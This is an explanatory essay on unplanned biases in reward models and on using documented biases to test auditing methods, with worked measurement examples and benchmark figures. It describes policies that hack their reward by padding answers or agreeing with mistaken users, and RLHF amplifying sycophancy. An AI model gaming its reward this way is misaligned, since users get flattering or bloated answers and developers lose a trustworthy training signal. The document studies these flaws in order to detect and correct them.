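# Natural Reward-Model Biases as a Test of Auditing Methods

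## Reward models, their unplanned biases and what an audit is

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number as a proxy for human preference. Companies that build language models use these scores to train chatbots, choose among draft answers and grade other systems. Depending on the model, an answer may score higher for its length, bullet points, confident tone or agreement with the user, whether or not these make it better. A consistent preference for an attribute that does not improve the response is called a *bias*.

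These biases arise in ordinary training without anyone designing them, and researchers have documented several in reward models that anyone can download. An audit is a search for flaws in a model, and it is hard to tell whether an auditing method works when nobody knows which flaws are there to find. Researchers can therefore use the documented biases to test auditing methods, as well as to repair the models.

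### How a reward model learns to score

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. In the standard design, which Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a small extra layer converts the language model's internal state at the end of the text into one number. Each training example contains a prompt and two responses. An annotator (a person, or sometimes another language model) has marked one response as chosen and the other as rejected.

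The Bradley–Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the scores to the choices. If r_A and r_B are the scores of responses A and B to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. The training loss for each pair is −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is about 0.31 when the chosen response leads by one point and 1.31 when it trails by one. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss.

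The probabilities depend only on differences in score. Adding 5 to every score does not change them, so a score of 12 means nothing by itself, and an auditor has to compare responses to the same prompt. The loss measures how well the scores predict the label and has no term for quality, so using any attribute that helps predict the label lowers the loss.

### How a bias reaches a trained model

The best-known use of the score is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model in training, called the policy, writes responses, and the reward model scores them. An algorithm then adjusts the policy towards higher scores, usually with a penalty for moving far from its starting point. Best-of-N selection involves no training: the developer samples N responses and returns the one with the highest score. Developers can also use scores to filter data. In rejection sampling, to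 which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* devotes a chapter, they train only on the high-scoring responses. Models of human preference can also replace human evaluators in comparisons between language models. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studies this use as well as training.

In each of these uses, the score is a proxy for what the developer wants. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *reward hacking* for cases where optimizing against an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance by the true standard. A policy that pads its answers because padding scores well is hacking its reward, even if it has no plan or intention to do so.

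Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the mechanism. In the idealized version of RLHF, the trained policy is a reweighting of the original one:

new probability of a response ∝ old probability × e^(β × score),

where β measures how hard the training pushes. Suppose that a bias adds one point to every response with some attribute, that responses with and without it otherwise score alike, and that β is 1. An attribute present in 50% of the original policy's answers then rises to 73%. One present in 1% rises only to about 2.7%, and one that never appears stays at zero, because there is nothing to reweight. Best-of-N selection can be harsher. If 10% of samples have the attribute and the bias is large enough to lift them above all the others, the best of 16 samples will have it about 81% of the time.

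Shapira and colleagues tested the direction of change the theory predicts, using questions where the user had voiced a false belief. They sorted the prompts by whether a reward model gave agreeing answers a higher average score than correcting ones, which it did on roughly 30–40% of them. They then ran best-of-N selection on answers from a different language model. As N grew, the share of agreeing winners rose on prompts where the reward model had scored agreement higher and fell on those where it had scored correction higher. Because the sorting used one language model's answers and the selection used another's, this is decent evidence that a bias measured in the reward model carries over to the optimized system's answers.

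A policy trained on a reward model does not necessarily pick up all of its biases. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, found that a leading reward model often gives higher scores to text with extra spaces between the words. They point out that a policy may never learn to add these spaces, because such text is so unlike anything it writes. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, make the general distinction between the responses an auditor uses to measure a reward model and those a policy produces during training. A bias can affect scores on the auditor's responses without affecting scores on the policy's. It may still be worth knowing about, since it is hard to predict what a policy will write during training.

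In one production case, OpenAI noticed that its models kept bringing goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, this signal tended to score outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" above outputs for the same task without them. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". As mentions of the creatures increased under the Nerdy prompt during training, they increased at nearly the same relative rate in samples without it. OpenAI suspects a loop in which developers reuse a model's own outputs as training data for the next round. That explanation rests on correlations over training, not on a controlled rerun, and the post does not specify what sort of system produced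 the reward. Users and staff saw the habit in released products before anyone examined the reward. Wang and colleagues argue for examining the reward model first, before a policy has trained against it.

### Why preference data produces biases

A preference label records which response won but not why (*From Constitutions to Control*, 2026). If careful answers tend to be better and also tend to contain lists, the labels will favor both carefulness and lists, and nothing in the loss makes the reward model credit only one of them. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which preference learning can reward attributes that predict the labels but don't track quality.

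Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for such patterns in 2,500 examples from the data behind Skywork, a widely used family of reward models. When only one response in a pair had list-style structure, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. For technical jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 65.5% preference corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.64 points, so a reward model with no other information would learn to add that much for structure.

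A real reward model has much more information to use, and it could in principle learn that lists add no value when the content is equal. To check, the researchers rewrote responses to strengthen one attribute at a time and compared how people and reward models judged the rewritten pairs. Averaged over five attributes, the presence of the attribute correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and at −0.12 with people's, so the models favoured attributes that people, if anything, slightly disliked.

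Although structure had a 65.5% imbalance in the training data, it was the attribute on which reward models and people disagreed least. When people were shown the same answer as prose and as a list, they often preferred the list too. An imbalance in the data therefore suggests a possible bias, but further measurement is needed to establish one.

Annotators can also cause a bias more directly, by preferring the wrong thing. Shapira and colleagues prove that if human choices fit the Bradley–Terry form, a reward model with unlimited data and capacity reproduces the annotators' average bias. If annotators favour answers that agree with a mistaken user, perhaps because agreement feels supportive or because they share the mistake, the reward model scores agreement higher. Collecting more labels from the same people would not help. Shapira and colleagues argue that this supports using feedback from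 written rules or other models, but that remedy looks uncertain. In *From Constitutions to Control*, the labels came from a language model following a written constitution that discouraged sycophancy (agreement or flattery at the expense of a correct or candid answer), and a reward model fitted to them still gave sycophancy a positive weight.

The underlying problem is one of identification. Lamparth and colleagues stress that many different reward functions explain the same set of preferences equally well, and more data of the same kind does not show which one is right. Attributes such as length and confidence also carry some real information about quality, and they correlate with one another. This makes biases hard to remove and hard for an auditor to identify. A reward model that seems to favor long answers may instead favor detail, or the hedges and headings that long answers tend to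 contain.

### Two ways to audit a reward model

A behavioural audit uses only the reward model's inputs and outputs. The auditor submits prompts and responses and looks for patterns in the scores. Wang and colleagues automate this process. A language model is given sampled responses with their scores and proposes attributes that might explain the differences. The program then tests each proposal on counterfactual pairs, which are two responses to the same prompt that differ, as nearly as possible, in a single attribute. Anyone who can query the reward model can run such an audit. Its weakness is that the auditor can notice an attribute only if it appears in the text or someone guesses it.

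An interpretability audit reads or changes the model's internal activations or weights. One tool is the linear probe, a direction in the activations that separates examples with an attribute from examples without it. Fein and colleagues build a probe for hedging by averaging the activations for answers that begin with an admission of uncertainty and subtracting the average for the same answers stated flatly. They then delete that direction from the activations and measure how the scores change. The auditor has to name the attribute first, so a probe suits a bias that someone already suspects. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites activations as a few active features, each of which may have a readable meaning. It allows a more open search because the auditor does not have to name an attribute in advance. Both tools require access to the model's internals, which is available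 for open-weight reward models but generally not for proprietary ones.

### Natural biases as an answer key

To test whether an audit works, one needs to know what it should find. Researchers therefore usually use a planted bias, which they train into a model so that auditors can look for it. A model deliberately given a flaw for research is called a *model organism*. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) contains a simple recipe for planting a bias, though it is used there to test a training method rather than an audit. The recipe is to add a fixed sycophantic prefix to 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones, and then train reward models on the result. If the prefixes are added independently, the response with the prefix is the chosen one in about 94% of the pairs in which only one response has it. The natural imbalance for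 list-style structure is much weaker, at 65.5%.

A natural bias is one that arose in ordinary training without anyone planting it. The proposal is to score audits against natural biases that researchers have already documented, which leaves the model as its developers released it. Most auditing benchmarks use planted flaws instead, and it is an open question how well success on those transfers to natural ones. A test built on natural biases has four parts.

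The *target model* is a specific reward model, identified by name and version. The claim that reward models give long answers higher scores is too general to use in a test, because some recent reward models penalize length.

The *answer key* is the list of biases established beforehand for that target. Each entry has to state both the attribute and the kind of prompt on which the bias appears. Wang and colleagues found that one Skywork model favoured lists when users asked for how-to guides but not on a broad mixture of prompts, so an auditor who tested only the broad mixture would be right to report no preference for lists.

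The *auditor*, whether a person, a program or a language model, must not know the key. This is hard to arrange because the well-documented biases are published, and a language model has probably read about them. Wang and colleagues did not tell their proposing model that it was looking for reward-model biases, because they feared it would recite the famous ones. But a model still has that knowledge when it isn't told the purpose, so a fair test also needs a no-access baseline, which is the score of an auditor who guesses the biases without examining the reward model.

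The *scoring rule* defines what counts as *rediscovery*, which is when an auditor finds a bias listed in the answer key without having been told about it. Exact matches will be rare. For example, Wang and colleagues' pipeline reported a preference for quotations attributed to a named official without a citation, and a follow-up check showed that the reward model favoured invented details more broadly. If the key lists "invented details", the quotation finding might receive full, half or no credit, and the rule must specify which before the audit begins. The rule must also cover reports of biases that are missing from the key. When the biases are natural, such a report may be a false alarm or may identify a genuine flaw that nobody had yet written down.

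## How to measure whether a reward model has a given bias

Each entry in an answer key needs evidence that the reward model gives higher scores to responses with some attribute, and evidence that the attribute does not make those responses better. Researchers get the evidence about scores by editing responses, by correlating scores with attributes in unedited responses, or by running a benchmark. They need a standard of quality from outside the reward model to judge whether the preference is a flaw.

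### Counterfactual pairs

Counterfactual pairs, two responses that should differ only in the attribute being tested, are meant to isolate that attribute's effect on the reward model's score. Comparing the average score of cheerful responses with the average of the rest does not isolate the effect of cheerfulness, as Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) explain in *RATE*. If the gloomy responses also have more typos, the difference in averages includes the effect of the typos, and it can be large even when the reward model ignores cheerfulness.

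Wang and colleagues reduce a set of such pairs to two numbers. The *bias strength* of a reward model R for an attribute A is the mean difference in reward:

R(A) = average over prompts and pairs of [R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₀)],

where x is the prompt, y₁ is the response with the attribute and y₀ is the response without it. The second number, J(A), is the share of the same pairs in which a judge prefers the response with the attribute, counting ties as half. Their judge is a strong language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They define A as a bias when R(A) is above 0 and J(A) is below 0.5. For invented details in answers about events that never happened, they measured an R(A) of 2.52 and a J(A) of 0.156. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 2.52 points amounts to a 93% preference for the response that the judge chose only 16% of the time.

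R(A) is in the reward model's own units, so its size means little without a reference point. Fein and colleagues scored good and bad answers from *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models. On average, one Skywork model scored the good answers 10.7 points higher than the bad ones, and a model from the Allen Institute for AI scored them 2.8 points higher. A one-point bias would be about a tenth of the average gap for the Skywork model and more than a third of it for the Allen Institute's. To account for this, Reber and colleagues divide effects by the spread of the scores. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead report a *skew rate*, the share of pairs in which the reward model gives a higher score to the version with more of the attribute.

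The mean and the share can disagree about the direction of a bias. If nine pairs differ by −0.1 and the tenth differs by +2, R(A) is +0.11 even though the response with the attribute scored lower in nine of the ten pairs. An answer key should therefore record both, along with a confidence interval.

### Rewriting both sides

Auditors usually make the pairs by asking a language model to rewrite a response and change only one attribute, but the model rarely changes only that attribute. Reber and colleagues observed that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos while making another edit. If the auditor compares the original with the rewrite, the measured effect includes the effects of any other changes.

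Their remedy is to rewrite the response a second time, back to its original state on the attribute, and to compare the two rewrites with each other. Here is an invented example, for a response that starts without the attribute:

| Version | Attribute present? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 2.0 |
| Rewrite that adds the attribute | Yes | 2.1 |
| Second rewrite, which removes it again | No | 1.5 |

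The naive effect is only 2.1 − 2.0 = +0.1, because rewriting itself lowered the score. The original and the second rewrite both lack the attribute, but the rewrite scores 0.5 lower, perhaps because the rewriter flattened the response's style. This drop affects both rewrites, so it cancels when the auditor compares them, and the corrected effect is 2.1 − 1.5 = +0.6.

When a response already has the attribute, the first rewrite removes it and the second restores it. The auditor then subtracts the first rewrite's score from the second's. Adding an attribute to responses that lack it may have a different effect from removing it where it occurs naturally, and Reber and colleagues define a separate average for each case. The answer key should include the wording of the instruction to the rewriter, because "Make this more helpful" and "make this more helpful by adding relevant information" define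 different attributes.

Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The first is that the rewriter's side effects do not depend on the direction of the edit. A rewriter would violate this if it trimmed the wording when adding a list but added connecting sentences when removing one. The second is that side effects change the score by the same amount whether or not the response has the attribute. This would fail if, for example, the auditor were measuring formality and a typo lowered the score more in a formal answer than in a casual one.

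The researchers also tested the method by estimating how much beginning with a vowel changes a reward model's score for a film review, an effect that should be about zero. They inserted typos only into reviews that began with a vowel. One of these reviews scored −7.6. Rewriting it to begin with a consonant also removed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Rewriting that version to begin with a vowel again left the score at −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate compares the original with the first rewrite and gives the vowel an effect of −2.0, while the double-rewrite estimate compares the two rewrites and gives zero. Over the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate became more negative as the researchers added typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

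This is a favourable test, because a rewriter that always fixes typos automatically satisfies the assumption about direction. The correction still makes a difference in practice, since the double rewrite gave much smaller effects for length and complexity than a plain comparison of averages on several leading reward models of the time.

Bharadwaj and colleagues built their pairs with the double rewrite, but Wang and colleagues mostly rewrote only one side. Their formal definition has a rewriter produce both sides, but most sampled responses lacked the attributes being tested, so to save money they used the unedited response as the side without the attribute. For one of their 17 final candidates, about a third of the unedited responses already had the attribute, which would pull R(A) towards zero. To guard against side effects, they told the rewriter to leave existing mistakes alone and repeated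 the measurement with rewriters from three companies. Agreement among the three makes it unlikely that a bias comes from one rewriter's unintended edits, but all three could make the same ones. If those shared edits improve the text, they should raise J(A) as well as R(A), which makes the candidate more likely to fail the judge's test. If they raise R(A) but lower J(A), the candidate would pass both tests and put a false entry in the key.

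Reber and colleagues paid roughly $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice, so there is no good reason to leave the second rewrite out of an answer key built today.

### Correlation, pooled and within a prompt

An edited response may be unlike anything a language model would write unprompted. To avoid this problem, the auditor can measure correlation in unedited responses. The auditor samples many responses, records the score and a feature such as length for each, and calculates how closely the two are related on a scale from −1 to +1.

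A *pooled* correlation uses the responses to all prompts in one calculation. A *within-prompt* correlation is calculated separately for each prompt, then averaged over prompts. The two can have opposite signs. Suppose that answers of 100 and 200 words to an easy question score 3 and 2, and that answers of 500 and 600 words to a harder question score 7 and 6. The longer answer scores lower on both questions, so the within-prompt correlation is −1. The pooled correlation is +0.88, because the harder question has both longer answers and higher scores.

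The Bradley–Terry loss does not fix the level of the scores from one prompt to the next, so a correlation pooled across prompts mixes the reward model's preferences with these differences in level.

In their experiments on length, Fein and colleagues used five reward models to score 64 candidate answers to each of several hundred open-ended instructions. An existing correction, which estimates the effect of length over all prompts together, cut the average size of the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037, almost removing the bias by that measure. The average size of the within-prompt correlation, however, went from about 0.10 to 0.116. Fein and colleagues had a stake in this result because they were comparing the correction with one of their own, but they credit the older method with doing what it was designed to do, which was to reduce the pooled correlation.

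Best-of-N selection and idealized RLHF both choose among answers to a single prompt, so the within-prompt figure is the relevant one for both. The pooled figure matters when scores are compared across prompts, such as when a developer keeps every training example that scores above a single cutoff.

Even a within-prompt correlation does not show that the reward model responds to length itself, since longer answers may also be more complete. Wang and colleagues consider defining bias strength as how much higher, on average, naturally sampled responses with the attribute score than those without it on the same prompt. This definition has the same weakness, but they set it aside for a different reason, that rare attributes hardly ever appear in a sample.

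The uncorrected difference is still useful, because optimization favours whatever correlates with a high score, whether or not it causes the score. Shapira and colleagues sorted their prompts by a difference of this kind, and it predicted which way best-of-N selection moved. Correlation is therefore good evidence of what optimization will amplify. But an answer key for an audit of the reward model needs counterfactual pairs, because they are better evidence of what the model is responding to.

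### Benchmarks of correct and incorrect answers

Benchmarks instead supply responses of known quality and count how often the reward model scores the better one higher. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is designed with style in mind, and researchers still use it, for instance in *AdaJudge* (2026).

Each of about 1,330 prompts has a correct answer and an incorrect one, both written in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Comparing every correct version with every incorrect version gives nine comparisons per prompt.

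| | Incorrect, concise | Incorrect, detailed | Incorrect, detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct, concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct, detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct, detailed with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The correct answer is more elaborate in the easy comparisons, the two answers match in style in the normal ones, and the incorrect answer is more elaborate in the hard ones. A reward model with no style preference should do about equally well on all three, while one that favours elaborate answers will do better on the easy comparisons than on the hard ones. In 2024, a leading Skywork reward model got 46.6% of the hard comparisons right, which is worse than guessing.

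The benchmark's own example shows how little a factual error can change a reward model's score. A reward model gave 4.48 points to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which makes it wrong. Adding a clause to the end of the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66.

For most prompts, GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the incorrect answers. Earlier benchmarks often took the better answer from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model could do well by rewarding the strong model's style. Liu and colleagues had people check the factual errors planted in the chat answers, and checked code and mathematics automatically.

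For an answer key, the gap between easy and hard accuracy is more useful than the overall score. A model that scores 90%, 70% and 50% on the easy, normal and hard comparisons has the same average as one that scores 70% on all three. But the gap does not identify the attribute behind the bias, because the concise versions are summaries that leave out content as well as words, and the Markdown versions are longer than the plain ones. In the safety questions, correct answers average 385 tokens (word pieces) with Markdown and 172 without it. An auditor would still have to build counterfactual pairs to find out whether the reward model rewards formatting or length.

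*RewardBench 2* is meant to measure general ability across several skills. It uses human-written prompts that did not appear in earlier benchmarks, and the reward model has to pick the right answer from more than two candidates. Answers are scored on correctness, not on agreement with a human or model judge. The benchmark has no grid of matched styles, so its accuracy figure cannot distinguish a reward model that judges content from one that relies on a style common in good answers.

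This benchmark can miss a serious bias. When Fein and colleagues tested the Skywork model that then led it, the model scored 89.4%. But when they put an admission of uncertainty in front of the correct answer, the rate at which it beat an incorrect one fell by an average of 27 percentage points. Deleting the hedging direction from the model's activations reduced that penalty to 0.8 points, while the benchmark score only changed from 89.4% to 89.3%.

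A bias changes a benchmark result only when it is larger than the gap in quality between the answers, which is often wide. A one-point bias rarely matters when the better answer leads by ten. It matters much more in best-of-N selection, where one language model writes all the candidates and many are about equally good. A bias can also raise the benchmark score if the correct answers happen to have the favoured attribute. And some biases concern text that a benchmark is unlikely to contain. For example, Wang and colleagues found that this same Skywork model rewards extra spaces between words.

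It is unclear how well benchmark rankings predict the results of training. Liu and colleagues report a strong correlation for their benchmark, while *RewardBench 2* notes that any such figure depends on which later tasks one chooses. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared three benchmarks of individual users' preferences. The best one's ranking of reward models correlated at only 0.26 with their ranking in best-of-N selection and 0.37 with their ranking after reinforcement learning. Correlations for the other two were between 0.03 and 0.14. Personal taste is especially hard to predict, so these numbers probably understate what a general benchmark can do.

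### What makes a preference a flaw

Reward models are supposed to have preferences, so a positive R(A) is not a flaw in itself.

Correctness is the firmest standard for judging bias. For school mathematics problems, Fein and colleagues compared an incorrect answer with a concise correct one and with a verbose correct one. They allow a reward model to favour some lengths, as long as length does not change how often the correct answer wins. For hedging, they require a plain correct answer to score at least as high as a hedged correct one, followed by a hedged incorrect answer and then a plain incorrect one. Most people would accept that ordering, but it includes a value judgement that an answer key cannot settle, which is that a hedged mistake is better than a confident one. The larger limitation is that most requests for advice, explanation or writing have no single correct answer.

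Human judgement can be used to measure more biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues showed people 100 counterfactual pairs for each attribute, collected three votes on each pair and took the majority. They assume that an ideal reward model would choose the version with more of the attribute about as often as people do, and on the same pairs, rather than half the time. They therefore report a *miscalibration rate*, the share of pairs on which the reward model and the human majority disagree. This rate can be high even when reward models and people choose that version equally often. For sycophancy, reward models chose the more agreeable answer about as often as people did, yet one set of reward models disagreed with the majority on 40.6% of the pairs.

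With only a hundred pairs, a share near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so small departures from human preference would not show up. A more serious problem is that a reward model that learned to reward flattery from its annotators will match them perfectly, so comparing the two won't reveal the bias. Human judgement is a sensible standard for whether a list is easier to read, but a poor one for whether a confident claim is true.

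Length and structure are often useful. A longer answer may contain something the user needed, and a list of steps is usually the right format for a recipe. A bias should therefore be defined as a preference for the attribute when the useful content is held fixed, and only on the kinds of prompt where the attribute doesn't help. These conditions are hard to meet in practice, but ignoring them does harm. Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned reward models on examples that penalized each of the five attributes they studied. Disagreement with people fell sharply for vagueness and jargon, but for structure, where the models had started close to human preference, it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. The training had made the models worse by treating a reasonable preference as a flaw, and an answer key that included "prefers lists" without qualification would make the same mistake.

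The easiest standard to apply is the judgement of a stronger model, as in J(A), but there is strong evidence that such judges have biases of their own. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that three commercial language models used as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) preferred the sycophantic version in roughly 75–85% of pairs, against about 50% for people. A judge like that would give sycophancy a J(A) well above 0.5, so the bias would never enter the key. *Cheems* (2025), which built a benchmark for Chinese reward models, also found that versions of it labelled by GPT-4o predicted the results of best-of-32 selection less well than the version labelled by people.

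Wang and colleagues reply that the choice of judge should not matter much so long as it is capable and broadly shares human values. They also removed by hand any candidate that they did not think people would find undesirable, and they print sample pairs so that readers can check. This is a fair defence of the biases they report. Extra spaces between words are bad by anyone's standard, though other entries on their list are more debatable, such as suggesting a mental health professional to someone distressed by a conspiracy theory. However, checking by hand cannot recover a bias that the judge approved because it shared that bias with the reward model.

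The standard should therefore depend on the attribute. Correctness can settle hedging, false agreement and invented facts. Format and tone need human votes on at least a sample of pairs, sorted by type of prompt. A judge model is good enough for defects that nobody would defend, but a poor choice for flattery, vagueness and length, where the judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested differed most from human preference.

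## Length, formatting, answer order and familiar writing style

The first biases researchers documented concern how an answer looks. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) made length the standard example by linking longer responses to higher rewards and to wordier policies. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reported similar effects for bold text, lists and other formatting. Developers have since chosen their training data to counter the preference for length, so researchers can't use the older papers as an answer key for a current reward model.

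### Length

Fein and colleagues measured length bias in five reward models. The oldest, from the OpenAssistant project, dates from 2023 and builds on the language model DeBERTa. Three belong to the second generation of Skywork models, which share a training process but start from different language models: Skywork-Llama-8B, Skywork-Qwen-8B and the much smaller Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. The fifth, AllenAI-Llama-8B, comes from the Allen Institute for AI. Wang and colleagues also audited Skywork-Llama-8B, so it is an obvious target for testing auditing methods.

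The experiment used grade-school mathematics problems because a solution can be lengthened without changing its answer. A small language model attempted each problem many times. The researchers checked the answers and kept one correct and one incorrect solution for each problem, which averaged 171 and 184 words respectively. The same language model then rewrote the correct solution to be at least two or three times as long, and these verbose versions averaged 477 words. The researchers tested whether a reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one as often when the correct solution was verbose as when it was concise.

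The DeBERTa model ranked the correct solution above a wrong one 49.5% of the time when the correct solution was concise and 83.7% of the time when it was verbose. The first figure is no better than guessing, so the model was mostly rewarding length. All four newer models did worse when the correct solution was verbose. AllenAI-Llama-8B fell from 81.2% to 56.2%, so it scored a wrong solution above a padded correct one 44% of the time. Fein and colleagues think that the effort to remove the old bias overcorrected.

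The same paper also contains three sets of correlations between score and length, and they don't all agree with the experiment:

| Reward model | Change in accuracy with the verbose solution (points) | Pooled correlation, RewardBench 2 | Within-prompt correlation, open-ended instructions | Within-prompt correlation, school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 | +0.611 | +0.168 | +0.297 |
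| Skywork-Llama-8B | −7.5 | +0.267 | +0.134 | +0.022 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −13.9 | +0.296 | +0.065 | −0.005 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −11.8 | +0.465 | +0.088 | −0.024 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25.0 | +0.369 | −0.061 | +0.030 |

(The pooled figures are rank correlations and the within-prompt ones are not, so the signs are easier to compare than the sizes.)

Padding a correct mathematics solution lowers Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy, but the model's scores rise with length across the responses in RewardBench 2. A reward model that favoured substance and disfavoured padding could produce both results, because the padding in the mathematics experiment was meant to add nothing, whereas a longer response in RewardBench 2 may contain more of what the user asked for. Pooling responses across prompts also mixes differences in score level between prompts into the RewardBench 2 result.

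Even on mathematics problems alone, the result depends on the choice of measure. For the last column, the researchers sampled 64 solutions to each problem from a small language model and correlated score with length within each problem. The correlations for the four newer models were between −0.024 and +0.030, which is practically zero. The penalty appears when a rewriter stretches a solution to nearly three times its length, but hardly at all over the range of lengths the language model produces on its own.

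The rewriter might also have caused some of the penalty. The experiment compares rewritten solutions with unedited ones, without the second rewrite that would cancel side effects. A small language model asked to add explanation and context to a solution may well add a mistake, which a good reward model should penalize. The paper describes a check of the sampled solutions but not of the lengthened ones. The result could still be right, but an auditor should repeat the experiment with a double rewrite before putting the result in a key.

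On open-ended questions, double-rewrite evidence shows a preference for longer answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues took single-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and made pairs of answers in which one was wordier. The preference models they tested chose the wordier answer in 60.1% of pairs. Their reward models were trained on an earlier generation of Skywork data, so the difference from the mathematics result could come from the models as well as the prompts.

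The effect of correcting a length bias also depends on the prompts. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published correction, fitted separately to open-ended instructions and to school mathematics. After the correction, all four newer models had within-prompt correlations between length and reward that were negative on the instructions and positive on the mathematics.

For Skywork-Llama-8B, an entry that reads only "length bias" would be nearly useless, because an auditor would get credit for reporting either a preference for long answers or the reverse. A usable entry would be something like "gives lower scores to correct school-mathematics solutions when they are padded to nearly three times their length". This entry would also be a better test, because someone who guesses from the older literature will say that reward models favour long answers, which is the opposite of the bias described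 here.

### Formatting

The most direct evidence about formatting in a current model comes from a check that Wang and colleagues ran before their own search. They tested seven attributes like those Zhang and colleagues had studied, including bold text, lists and emojis, and used three language models to write the counterfactual pairs. On 512 prompts from a broad mixture of instruction and preference datasets, Skywork-Llama-8B favoured only one of the seven, bold text. On 64 synthetic prompts asking for guides to everyday tasks, it also strongly favoured lists.

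Wang and colleagues describe this as roughly consistent with the earlier work. The reward model that Zhang and colleagues evaluated also heavily favoured bold text, and it disfavoured exclamation marks and emojis. The preference for bold has therefore appeared in two separately trained reward models, which is reasonable evidence for it. Emojis are a useful entry because they are so strongly associated with chatbot style that an auditor who guesses might well list them, while the evidence is that they don't help the score.

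The check doesn't show whether a preference for bold is a flaw. It measured only rewards and included no human votes on whether the bold version was better, and bold text can make an answer easier to skim. A preference for lists on how-to prompts is even less clearly a flaw, because people often preferred lists too in Bharadwaj and colleagues' comparisons. Bold text could go into a key once people have voted on a sample of the pairs. Lists on how-to prompts should probably stay out, but an auditor who reports that preference has described the model correctly and shouldn't lose points for a false alarm.

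Benchmarks point to a much larger preference for style in general, at least in somewhat older models. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, measured three reward models, two of which they then tried to correct. They divided the pairs in RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, according to whether the better answer was the longer or the shorter one. They also ran *RM-Bench*, whose hard comparisons give the incorrect answer the more elaborate style. The figures are percentages of pairs in which the reward model chose the better answer:

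| Reward model | RewardBench, better answer longer | RewardBench, better answer shorter | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM (2 billion parameters) | 89.9 | 89.3 | 86.7 | 45.7 |
| FsfairX (7 billion) | 95.1 | 77.9 | 88.4 | 49.8 |
| INF-ORM (70 billion) | 96.7 | 95.7 | 92.8 | 52.4 |

On RewardBench, only FsfairX does much worse when the better answer is shorter. On RM-Bench, all three models lose about 40 points between the easy and hard comparisons, and the 70-billion-parameter model does barely better than chance on the hard ones. This is probably because the answers in many RewardBench pairs differ more in quality than those in RM-Bench, where two answers may differ by a single factual error. An auditor who looked only at the RewardBench split would conclude that two of these three models had no problem with style.

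Shinoda and colleagues made similar splits for other attributes, and these illustrate why a split is weaker evidence than an edit. FsfairX chose the better answer 90.8% of the time when that answer had more exclamation marks and 71.1% of the time when it had fewer. The other two models show smaller gaps in the same direction, but the counterfactual evidence from Zhang and colleagues' reward model has the opposite sign. Both results could be right, since the models differ, but it seems more likely that answers with exclamation marks differ from the others in several ways and that the split picks up all of them. The split for bold text is even weaker evidence. When the better answer had less bold, every accuracy is either 100% or 66.67%, which suggests that the comparison rests on a handful of pairs, possibly three.

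### Jargon and vagueness

Bharadwaj and colleagues compared reward models with people on five attributes: length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. Jargon means technical vocabulary that the question doesn't call for. Their example, about the benefits of exercise, replaces a plain remark about blood pressure and body weight with one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Vagueness means covering many points with general claims instead of making a few specific ones.

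They used 100 questions for each attribute. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, they generated questions that already contained an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy. For vagueness, they used research questions about language processing, 78 written by people and 22 generated, reasoning that a scientific question needs a specific answer. This choice was sensible, but it limits any resulting entry to questions of that kind.

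Across all five attributes, the models disagreed with the majority of human voters on 39.4% of pairs. The reward models disagreed on more than 50% of pairs for both jargon and vagueness, so they matched people less well than random guessing would.

The way the study counts ties probably inflates these rates somewhat. Voters could call a pair a tie, but the disagreement formula records only whether the majority preferred the version with more of the attribute. A tied vote therefore counts as a vote against the jargon, and a reward model that scores the jargon version slightly higher counts as disagreeing with people who had no preference. The direction of the result still looks safe, because ties would have to be common to explain a rate above 50%, and the models also chose jargon and vagueness much more often than people did.

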